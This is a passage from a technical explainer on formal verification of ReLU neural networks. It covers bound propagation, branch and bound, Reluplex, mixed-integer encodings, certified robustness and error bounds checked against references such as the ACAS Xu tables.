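- If x ≥ 0.5, the second unit is on and f(x) = 2 − 2x, which also lies between 0 and 1.

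Both cases are exact, because the only bend in the graph is now at their boundary.

For the spiked network, a single split at the peak is almost enough. When x is at most 0.505, the ReLUs with bends at 0.505 and 0.506 are off, and the upper bound is 1.9901. When x is at least 0.505, only the ReLU with its bend at 0.506 is unstable, and the upper bound is 1.99. The larger bound covers both cases, so the verifier has proved that the output stays below 2.

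| Method | Upper bound, tent network | Upper bound, spiked network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 992 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slopes | 1 | 500.94 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 1 | 1.9901 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1.99 |

If the bound for a case is still too loose, the verifier splits that case again. It stops when every case meets the specification or when it finds a counterexample. The process must end because the network is linear in each case once every unstable ReLU is fixed as on or off. But with n unstable ReLUs, there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases.

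The order of the splits therefore matters. Verifiers commonly estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound and choose the one with the largest estimated improvement. A verifier can also split the inputs, for example by halving the range of one sensor reading. This may work for a network with five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so most verifiers for image networks split ReLUs.

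### Making the splits count: β-CROWN

In a network with one input, fixing a ReLU just shortens the interval for x. In a network with thousands of inputs, the condition "this ReLU is off" cuts through the set of inputs at a slant, and the quick method of setting each input to one of its limits cannot account for this cut. Plain bound propagation fixes the ReLU but still calculates the bound over all the original inputs. In the tent network, it would fix the second unit as off and bound 2x over the whole of [0, 1], which gives an upper bound of 2 even though x cannot exceed 0.5 in this case.

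A verifier can also get stuck if it ignores the conditions that each split places on the input. In the spiked network, the ReLUs with bends at 0.504 and 0.505 cannot be off while the one at 0.506 is on, because no x is both below 0.504 and above 0.506. A calculation that ignores these conditions can still give this impossible case an upper bound of 494, and the verifier cannot split further because every ReLU is already fixed. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete for this reason. They used a linear programming solver to detect the impossible cases, but only when the faster method got stuck, because the solver was slow.

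In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed the need for the solver. Their method adds each condition to the bound, multiplied by a number β that is zero or positive. When the tent network's second unit is off, 0.5 − x is never negative, so adding a multiple of it can't make an upper bound invalid:

f(x) ≤ 2x + β(0.5 − x) = (2 − β)x + 0.5β

With β = 0, the highest value over [0, 1] is still 2, but with β = 2 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1. The verifier uses gradient steps to find good values of β and the slopes α together, and again every permitted value gives a valid bound.

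The same technique detects impossible cases. For the contradictory pair in the spiked network, the verifier adds β(0.504 − x) + β(x − 0.506), which equals −0.002β. Raising β lowers the upper bound without limit, which can happen only if the case contains no inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this method is sound and complete.

β-CROWN was tested on three networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes, with 100 problems per network and a one-hour limit per problem. On the first network, an older method based on linear programming examined about 1,000 cases per problem, took 39 minutes on average and ran out of time on 36% of the problems. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per problem, took two minutes on average and ran out of time on 3%. Much of the gain comes from graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. β-CROWN took almost twice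 as long with a simpler rule for choosing splits.

If a verifier runs out of time, it still has a valid bound, which is the worst bound among the cases it has neither divided further nor proved. Branch and bound is therefore useful even for problems too hard to finish. The current tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 contest. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also adds constraints called cutting planes to tighten its bounds, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

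### Reluplex

Some complete verifiers start from an exact description of the network instead of a loose bound. They write the network and the negation of the specification as a list of constraints, then use a solver to search for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network meets the specification.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times.

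Suppose Reluplex has to find an x for which the tent network's output is at least 1.5. If it ignores the second ReLU's rule, it can choose x = 0.75 and set that unit's output to 0, which gives a network output of 1.5. But the rule requires the unit to return 0.25 at that x, which lowers the network's output to 0.5. If repairs do not resolve the conflict, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. With the unit off, x is at most 0.5, but 2x ≥ 1.5 requires x to be at least 0.75. With the unit on, x is at least 0.5, but 2 − 2x ≥ 1.5 requires x to be at most 0.25. Neither case has a solution, so the output is always below 1.5.

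Reluplex was slow on ACAS Xu by today's standards, but it was a large advance at the time. Proving property 3, the rule for head-on encounters, took about eight hours for 42 networks, or 11 minutes each. Finding the counterexample to property 8 took 11 hours, and one proof for a single network took 50 hours. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so splitting all of them would create up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, yet Reluplex needed only about 1,240 splits per network for property 3. Katz and colleagues also tested Gurobi, a commercial solver, on eight simpler properties. Gurobi solved three in about a second each but did not solve the other five within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

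In these early proofs, Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers because exact fractions were too slow. It measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this did not guarantee soundness. Other verifiers allow for rounding in the bounds themselves. Rossetti, who remarks that in safety-critical work "a wrong proof is worse than no proof", gives the example of DeepPoly, a linear relaxation method similar to CROWN.

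### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming solves linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe a ReLU exactly, it needs one extra variable, a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Tjeng and colleagues encode y = ReLU(z), for z between l and u, with four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be 0 or less. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be 0 or more. For the tent network's unstable unit, z = x − 0.5, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the last two inequalities become y ≤ 0.5a and y ≤ x − 0.5a. The solver then finds that the largest value of 2x − 4y is 1, at x = 0.5.

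This encoding is closely related to linear relaxation. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the best choice is a = x, and the two inequalities then give y ≤ 0.5x, which is the upper line from before. Solvers typically begin with this relaxed problem and split on a only where necessary, so mixed-integer programming is a form of branch and bound.

Tighter limits l and u make verification much faster. Tjeng and colleagues took an average of 3.5 seconds per image to verify a network that recognises handwritten digits. When they replaced each pair of limits with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, the average rose to 77 minutes. The looser encoding is still correct, but it leaves the solver many more cases to rule out.

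### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input to a ReLU network leads to a specified kind of output, such as a violation of the specification. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all, and nobody has found one.

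Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them, so the result stands. The first half must show that a computer can check a solution quickly. Katz and colleagues used an input to the network as the solution, but they did not show that a suitable input can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly decide whether a suitable input exists.

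The second half shows that a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true at once. To turn a formula into a network, let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false, and build the logic as follows:

| Logic | Network |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − A |
| A or B or C | 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) |
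| All m clauses are true | The clause outputs add up to m |

If A, B and C are all 0, the second expression gives 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one of them is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the expression gives 1. Therefore, provided the inputs are all 0 or 1, the network can output m exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula.

That condition was where the original construction failed. Inputs to a network can take any value between 0 and 1, and the component meant to exclude the values in the middle did not exclude them. With A = 0.5, for example, the clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" both come out as 1, although they contradict each other. Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty component with

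ReLU(0.5 − A) + ReLU(A − 0.5) − 0.5

and required it to equal 0. This happens only when A is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with a single layer of ReLUs and one output. It is also NP-hard for deeper networks whose only constants are zero, one negative value and one positive value. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem.

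Because verification is NP-complete, every complete verifier will be slow on some networks, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. But NP-completeness doesn't determine how common such networks are, and an incomplete verifier may still prove many properties quickly. A false claim can also be easy to refute, since one lucky guess at a counterexample is enough.

In practice, the number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues checked whether small changes to images of handwritten digits could change the predicted digit, and recorded how many ReLUs could switch on or off under those changes:

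| Network | ReLUs in total | Unstable ReLUs, average | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, first training method | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Small, second training method | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Large, first training method | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |

The two small networks have the same structure, but one took almost 40 times as long to check, partly because its training had left more ReLUs unstable. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as either small one but took less time to check than the slower of the two. Tjeng and colleagues also verified a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs on colour photographs, and ran out of time on only 0.31% of them.

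Those results depend on a small input domain. Widening it makes more ReLUs unstable, so a proof about slight changes to one image may take seconds while a proof about all images is infeasible. Katz and colleagues ran into this problem when Reluplex timed out on property 7 of ACAS Xu, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. The property involved only one network of 300 ReLUs, but it covered a wide range of situations.

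## Stability under small changes, and why it is not accuracy

Proofs are easiest on a small input domain, and researchers most often choose the immediate surroundings of a single example. A network is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same throughout such a region. For a classifier c, an input x and a radius ε, this means:

c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

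For images, "distance" usually has one of two meanings. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The Euclidean or L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to others. If the network outputs a number, stability requires that the number change by no more than a stated tolerance.

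Interest in this property grew out of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gets them wrong. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changes a network's answer from "red light" to "green light".

### One labelled example is enough

Nobody can formally specify which images show a red light. Local robustness avoids this problem because a person only has to label one photograph and require the network to give every image within ε of it the same label. A test set of 10,000 labelled images therefore already supplies 10,000 specifications. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call this approach "data as specification" in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* and report that most verification work uses it. The usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that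 the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust.

The regions are small, however. For a standard set of handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues found that the regions around the training images covered 0% of the test images. Even if a verifier proved stability in every region, the proofs would not apply to a newly written digit.

Geng and colleagues instead propose defining a region by which of the network's ReLUs are on or off. For each digit, they list the ReLUs that are nearly always on, or nearly always off, for training images of that digit. A verifier then tries to prove that the network labels every input with this pattern as that digit. The verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. But the pattern comes from the network, so if an image of a 7 produces a verified pattern for 1, the proof guarantees that the network will mislabel it as a 1.

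### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|

The tent network rises with slope 2 and falls with slope −2, so L = 2. Suppose a clinic treats a patient whenever f(x) is at least 0.5. At x = 0.5 the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the threshold, so the decision cannot change unless the reading moves by more than 0.5/2 = 0.25. No larger radius would be valid, because the decision changes just below 0.25 and just above 0.75.

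A known Lipschitz constant also makes testing much more informative. The 101 test readings from 0 to 1 were 0.01 apart, so every reading in that range is within 0.005 of a tested one. With L = 2 and no test output above 1, the output can't exceed 1.01 anywhere in the range. Adding the hidden spike raises L to 1,002, and the same tests then prove only that the output is at most 6.01.

For a classifier with several scores, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified Euclidean radius as

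(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L)

If L is known, this takes a single run of the network, but computing L exactly is NP-hard (*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025). Engineers usually multiply the constants of the individual layers instead. In the tent network, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, x − 0.5) and has constant √2. The ReLUs have constant 1, and the final weighted sum, with weights 2 and −4, has constant √20. The product is about 6.3, more than three times the true value. Using it reduces the certified radius at x = 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.08.

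Engineers can avoid much of this looseness by building every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and training the network to keep its scores far apart. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its largest network classified 57.0% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The approach does not yet work for language models. Their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no network of this type certified at comparable radii.

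### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large, but the guarantee is about a new classifier built from it. The new classifier adds random noise to the input, runs the original network on many noisy copies and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

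R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy is classified as the leading class, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 shades each.

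Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If 99% of the copies get the leading class, that boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A move of length 1 is two standard deviations, so the centre is still 0.326 standard deviations short of the boundary, and 63% of the copies still get the leading class. At a length of 1.16, the centre reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. No larger radius can be proved without more information about the original network.

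In practice the guarantee holds only with high probability, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so users estimate it from a sample of noisy copies of the input. Even if the network assigns every copy to the same class, users need 688 copies to be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99. Each certified decision therefore requires hundreds of runs of the network.

Smoothing has nevertheless done better than Lipschitz networks at larger radii. On ImageNet at radius 1, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 37% in 2019, with a standard accuracy of 57%. The largest network that Hu and colleagues trained for that radius reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a standard accuracy of 41.0%, although its certificates hold with certainty rather than with high probability.

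### Certified training and its cost

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training examples. Adversarial training first searches for a small change to each example that fools the network, then trains on the altered examples. This makes the network harder to fool but not easier to verify. Certified training bounds the network's output over the whole region around each example, as a verifier would, and adjusts the network to improve the worst case the bound allows.

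Interval propagation works best for training, even though its bounds are the loosest. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to its smoothness, since training proceeds by small steps and tighter bounds can respond to those steps erratically. The best current methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training, then verify the finished network with branch and bound.

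The 2026 verification contest included a problem set called Challenging Certified Training, drawn from six networks trained in this way. Ladner and colleagues report the results of checking 10,000 test images per network. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet is harder, with 200 classes.

| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks timed out |
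|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

The normal CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 gets 43% of unaltered photographs wrong, and for another 22% its answer is right but unproved. In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Certified accuracy counts these as failures, so a low figure may be due to the verifier rather than the network. If every unfinished check on the wide network at 2/255 had succeeded, its certified accuracy would have been 74.6% instead of 60.28%.

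*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports similar results, with 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. Training on interval bounds alone gives 35.28% at 8/255, so the newer methods have barely raised certified accuracy at that radius, though they have raised standard accuracy from 48.51% to 53.69%. SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, does better on both, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% standard accuracy.

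Melis and colleagues also compared their network at 8/255 with an adversarially trained one of the same structure:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Still right under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The figure for the adversarially trained network is an estimate, because the verifier could not prove stability for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each and the researchers stopped there. That network's ordinary accuracy was 20 points higher and it withstood more of the attacks, but a stronger attack might still defeat it. The stability of the other network, which had certified training, is known almost exactly, because at most 0.85% of the test images remain in doubt.

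### Stable and wrong

A network that always gives the same answer has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it is perfectly stable but useless, like the estimator that always predicted 1,000 hours. Networks whose output does vary can also be stable and wrong. If the right dose again equals the reading, the tent network's output is at least 0.7 too low for every reading between 0.9 and 1, even though it varies by no more than 0.2 over that range.

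Certified accuracy excludes such cases by counting only correct answers, which requires labeled test images. Inputs in actual use have no labels, so Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate for a new input shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about a patient, the certificate guarantees that it would give the same wrong answer for every slightly different patient.

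Stability causes errors where the right answer changes. Suppose patients need treatment when their reading is 0.5 or more. A classifier that is locally robust with radius 0.01 at a reading of 0.495 must give the same answer at 0.505, so it is wrong about one of the two. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe a weaker requirement called targeted robustness, which forbids only a particular change of answer. Their example is a network that predicts whether a driver's reactions will be slow, medium or fast. A verifier could prove that small input changes never turn "fast" into "slow", while still allowing "fast" to become "medium" near the boundary.

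Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated the fault on handwritten digits. They tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered digits so that people would read them as different ones. The network's output matched the human labels for 60% of the images altered by a program, and for only 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed only that the network's answer would stay the same, even when the digit in the image had changed.

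A smaller radius reduces the problem, since a change of 2/255 will rarely turn one object into another, but no single radius suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then changed the original photograph by the same Euclidean distance using random noise, and the result still showed a goldfinch. They proved that finding a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. Choosing the region therefore requires some knowledge of the right answers, which local robustness had seemed to make unnecessary.

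### Small changes and real disturbances

Disturbances to a camera in use are seldom small in the L∞ sense. Fog, dirt or a slight turn of the camera can change many pixels by far more than 8 shades. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial changes rarely occur by chance. An attacker can make them deliberately, but isn't limited to tiny pixel changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, for example, show a road sign on which someone had physically altered the digit 3.

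The same methods can cover other kinds of change. One problem set in the 2026 contest covers all the images a camera could record as it moves or turns. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier must prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) extends smoothing to changes of this kind. So far the practical results are limited. The camera problems that Ladner and colleagues describe involve movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of around 0.00025 degrees, and the value of a proof about generated digits depends on how well the second network generates them.

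Local robustness is most realistic when the inputs are measurements. If a sensor is accurate to within 0.01, then ε = 0.01 covers its expected errors, and with L = 2 the tent network's dose is within 0.02 of the dose it would give for the true value. A sensor stuck at one value can be wrong by much more than 0.01, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

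## Accuracy for every input

A guarantee of accuracy for every input requires a right answer for every input, whereas local robustness requires one only at the centre of each region. The error bound is |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε, where g(x) is the right answer. It limits the output f(x) to a range that depends on the input, from g(x) − ε to g(x) + ε. Proving the bound therefore requires a reference, which is an independent way to calculate the right answer or at least to bound it.

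Compare the tent network f with its upside-down version, 1 − f, and suppose that f is right for every reading:

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 − f(x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error of 1 − f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks have an output range of exactly [0, 1] and a Lipschitz constant of 2, so they satisfy the same fixed range and Lipschitz bounds. Yet 1 − f makes the largest possible error on the scale at three of these five readings.

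The easiest case is a reference g built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Then f − g is also a network, and a verifier can bound its output like any other. For example, if the right dose is g(x) = x, then f(x) − x equals x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 3x beyond it. The difference lies between −1 and 0.5, so the smallest valid ε is 1.

Few useful references have this form. Often the right answer is a fact about the world, such as where a car is on the road, but the network receives only an image.

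### Tiler

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed how to prove error bounds in that situation. Their specification consists of a state space, which contains every relevant state of the world, and an observation process, which determines the inputs each state can produce. For a camera above a road, the state is the camera's position, and the observation process is the geometry that turns a position into an image. Calculating the image from the position is straightforward, but recovering the position from the image is hard, so a network is trained to do it.

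The input domain then contains only images that some position can produce, and each comes with its right answer. The method, called Tiler, has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into small tiles that cover all of it.
2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest right answer, l and u.
3. Compute a box that contains every input the tile's states can produce.
4. Use a verifier to find limits l′ and u′ on the network's output over that box.
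5. Calculate the tile's error bound, e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

The bound is sound because every input in the domain comes from a state in some tile. The right answer for that state is between l and u, and the network's output is between l′ and u′ because the input is in the tile's box. The output can therefore be too high by at most u′ − l and too low by at most u − l′. The larger of these is the tile's error bound e, and the largest e over all tiles bounds the error over the whole domain. If two states with different right answers can produce the same image, no network can be right about both, and Tiler measures the error against the answer further from the output.

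For classifiers, a tile passes if it has only one correct class and the verifier proves that this class always gets the highest score. A tile that straddles the border between two classes cannot pass, however good the network is.

Tiler's bounds are somewhat loose even when the verifier is exact. Suppose the network is a perfect copy of the tent function, the reading is the state, and each tile is 0.1 wide. On the tile from 0 to 0.1, the right answer lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does the output. Tiler calculates e = 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, although the true error is 0, and the other nine tiles give the same result. Like interval arithmetic, Tiler treats the right answer and the output as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same x. Tiles 0.01 wide reduce the bound to 0.02 but require ten times as many checks.

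### The road-camera study

Yang and Rinard tested Tiler on a simulated straight road with a centreline and two side lines. The camera could move sideways over a range of 80 units, each roughly 5 centimetres, and turn through 120 degrees. A small network estimated the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from each greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels.

There were 960,000 tiles, each measuring 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. For each tile, the program calculated the range of brightness each pixel could take, then used the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues to find the lowest and highest estimates of offset and angle. Solving all 3.84 million optimisation problems, four per tile, took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly half a second of processor time per problem.

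| | Offset | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|
| Range of states | 80 units | 120° |
| Proven limit on the error | 12.66 units | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units | 4.08° |

The true worst offset error is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or about 46 to 63 centimetres, which is large for a road with 2.5-metre lanes. But for 99% of the state space, the proven limit is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. The 99% is a share of possible positions, not of driving time, so a car that often drives at an awkward angle could spend much more than 1% of its time in the remaining states.

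The gap between the proven error bound and the largest sampled error was below 1.41 units for 99% of the state space. The correct answer varies by only 0.1 within a tile, so the slack in Tiler's formula adds at most 0.1 to a bound. The rest of the gap must come from errors that the samples missed and from the boxes, which treat each pixel separately and so include images that no camera position could produce.

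Smaller tiles gave tighter bounds but usually took longer in total. Tiles wider than 0.2 were also slow, because more of the network's ReLUs became unstable. The number of state variables limits the method more than tile size does. If the camera's height also varied and was divided into 100 steps, there would be 96 million tiles, and the same computers would need about two months.

The guarantee also applies only to this idealised scene, which has no shadows, rain or other cars. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether a given image could come from the scene, but it is easy to check whether the image lies in at least one of the boxes. The proof does not cover images that lie in none of them, which probably include most real photographs.

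### Tables as references

Some tasks already have a reference because the network replaces something older. The ACAS Xu networks replaced tables that give the right advisory for a grid of encounters, so anyone with the tables can check the networks entry by entry.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, did this for five of the 45 networks. The networks agreed with 92% to 99% of the table's entries where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but with only 57% to 70% where the table required a turn. Overall agreement is therefore misleading, because most encounters need no manoeuvre and the networks do worst on those that need one. Some of the disagreements over turns may be mild, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one.

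One remedy is to keep the table entries that the network gets wrong. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, fixed both aircraft's speeds and divided the remaining encounters into 304,000 boxes, with neighbouring table entries at the corners. A box passed if every advisory the network could give there matched the table's advisory at one of the corners. A fast incomplete verifier settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. Complete verifiers then needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest, mostly in regions where the system orders a turn. In flight, the system uses the stored entries in any box that failed and the network everywhere else.

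Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied the idea to simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the exceptions:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
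| Plain list of advisories, one byte per grid point | About 2 MiB | About 35 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every grid point by construction, even with a poor network, because a worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. This guarantee covers only the grid points, and the system rounds every other encounter to the nearest one. Damour and colleagues, by contrast, verified whole boxes.

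The last row of the table follows from the number of grid points, about 2.2 million and 36 million. In both cases a plain list would be smaller than the network with its exceptions. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact encoding would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. They compare their sizes with the 4 GiB needed for the operational tables, but those tables describe a much larger system. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a full-scale version would be considerably larger.

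Boniol and colleagues converted each of the actual ACAS Xu tables into a binary decision diagram instead of a network. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the input's binary digits, and it stores identical parts only once. Neighbouring encounters usually have the same advisory, so the diagrams are compact. Each 944 MB table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB with no errors. On a desktop computer, a decision took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.58 for the networks. But the diagrams omit the scores behind each advisory, so they cannot handle several intruders at once.

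This result weakens the case for using a network when a complete table is available and compresses well. A network is more useful when the reference is too slow to use for each decision, or when, like the camera model, it calculates inputs from answers rather than the reverse.

The reference may also violate other required properties. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten ACAS Xu properties directly on the tables, and four of them failed in at least one table. Networks that reproduced the tables exactly would therefore violate the same four. One network violated property 8 although the corresponding table satisfies it, so in that case the error came from the network. When a table and a property conflict, no proof can show which describes the right behaviour, so the people responsible for the system have to decide.

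### Formulas and physical models

A formula gives the right answer between grid points too, but its graph is often curved, while a ReLU network's graph is made of straight pieces. If the right answer is x² and the network outputs x, the error is x − x², which reaches 0.25 at x = 0.5 even though the two agree at 0 and 1. The verifier therefore has to bound the formula as well as the network.

*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) bounds the worst-case error of networks that approximate the equations of an electricity grid. Finding the exact worst-case error is intractable, so the method solves a simpler problem whose answer is guaranteed to be at least as large. The bounds apply only where the network's own output lies within the grid's operating limits. Such problems are becoming easier to state in a standard way. Ladner and colleagues report that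 the file format introduced for the 2026 verification contest allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification, which the previous version did not.

Some functions can be computed only by slow simulation, so their correct values are known only at the inputs someone has simulated. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a Collins Aerospace method for networks with few inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where a proof fails, it generates more data and divides the region further. The company used the method to verify an avionics function.

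Any such method also needs a Lipschitz constant, or some similar limit, for the right answer. Otherwise the right answer could have a hidden spike between two known points, just as a network's output can.

For some decisions, errors in one direction matter far more than errors in the other. A driver can tolerate an overestimate of the braking distance, but an underestimate may cause a crash. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) trains a network to stay close to a reference function and guarantees that its output never falls below that function. Adding a second network that never overestimates would give an interval that is certain to contain the right answer. An ordinary error bound also gives a one-sided guarantee. If f(x) is always within ε of the truth, then f(x) + ε is never too low, though it may be up to 2ε too high. A tutorial given at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification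 of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, also uses networks that estimate braking distance as its running example.

An error bound can also fix a weakness in proofs about controlled systems, which often replace the real physics with a network trained to imitate it. *Neural Abstractions*, by Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, trains a network to imitate known equations of motion and proves a bound on its error. A safety proof can then allow for that error at every step. Suppose that in the model, the earlier cart is at least 1 inside the edge of the safe zone after every step. If the model is wrong by at most 1 per step, the real cart stays in the zone too. The equations may still be wrong about the real cart.

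Real sensors add noise, so one state can produce many readings. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) accounts for this noise in verifying a network that estimates the amount of fuel in an aircraft from sensor readings. The reference is a physical model that predicts the readings for a given amount of fuel. The verification took about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores and showed how the largest possible error varies with the aircraft's roll and pitch.

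Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so the proof covers only cases where each quantity varies by at most three standard deviations. Together, these cases account for 96.81% of the probability. This would be expected for twelve independent quantities, since each stays within that range 99.73% of the time and 0.9973¹² is about 0.968. In the other 3% or so of cases, the estimate may still be accurate, but the error bound is not guaranteed to hold.

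### Learned image generators

No exact formula describes how real roads look. In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) instead used a second neural network, trained to generate the image for each state. They attached this generator to the network under test and ran the verifier on the combined network, which takes a state as input and returns an estimate.

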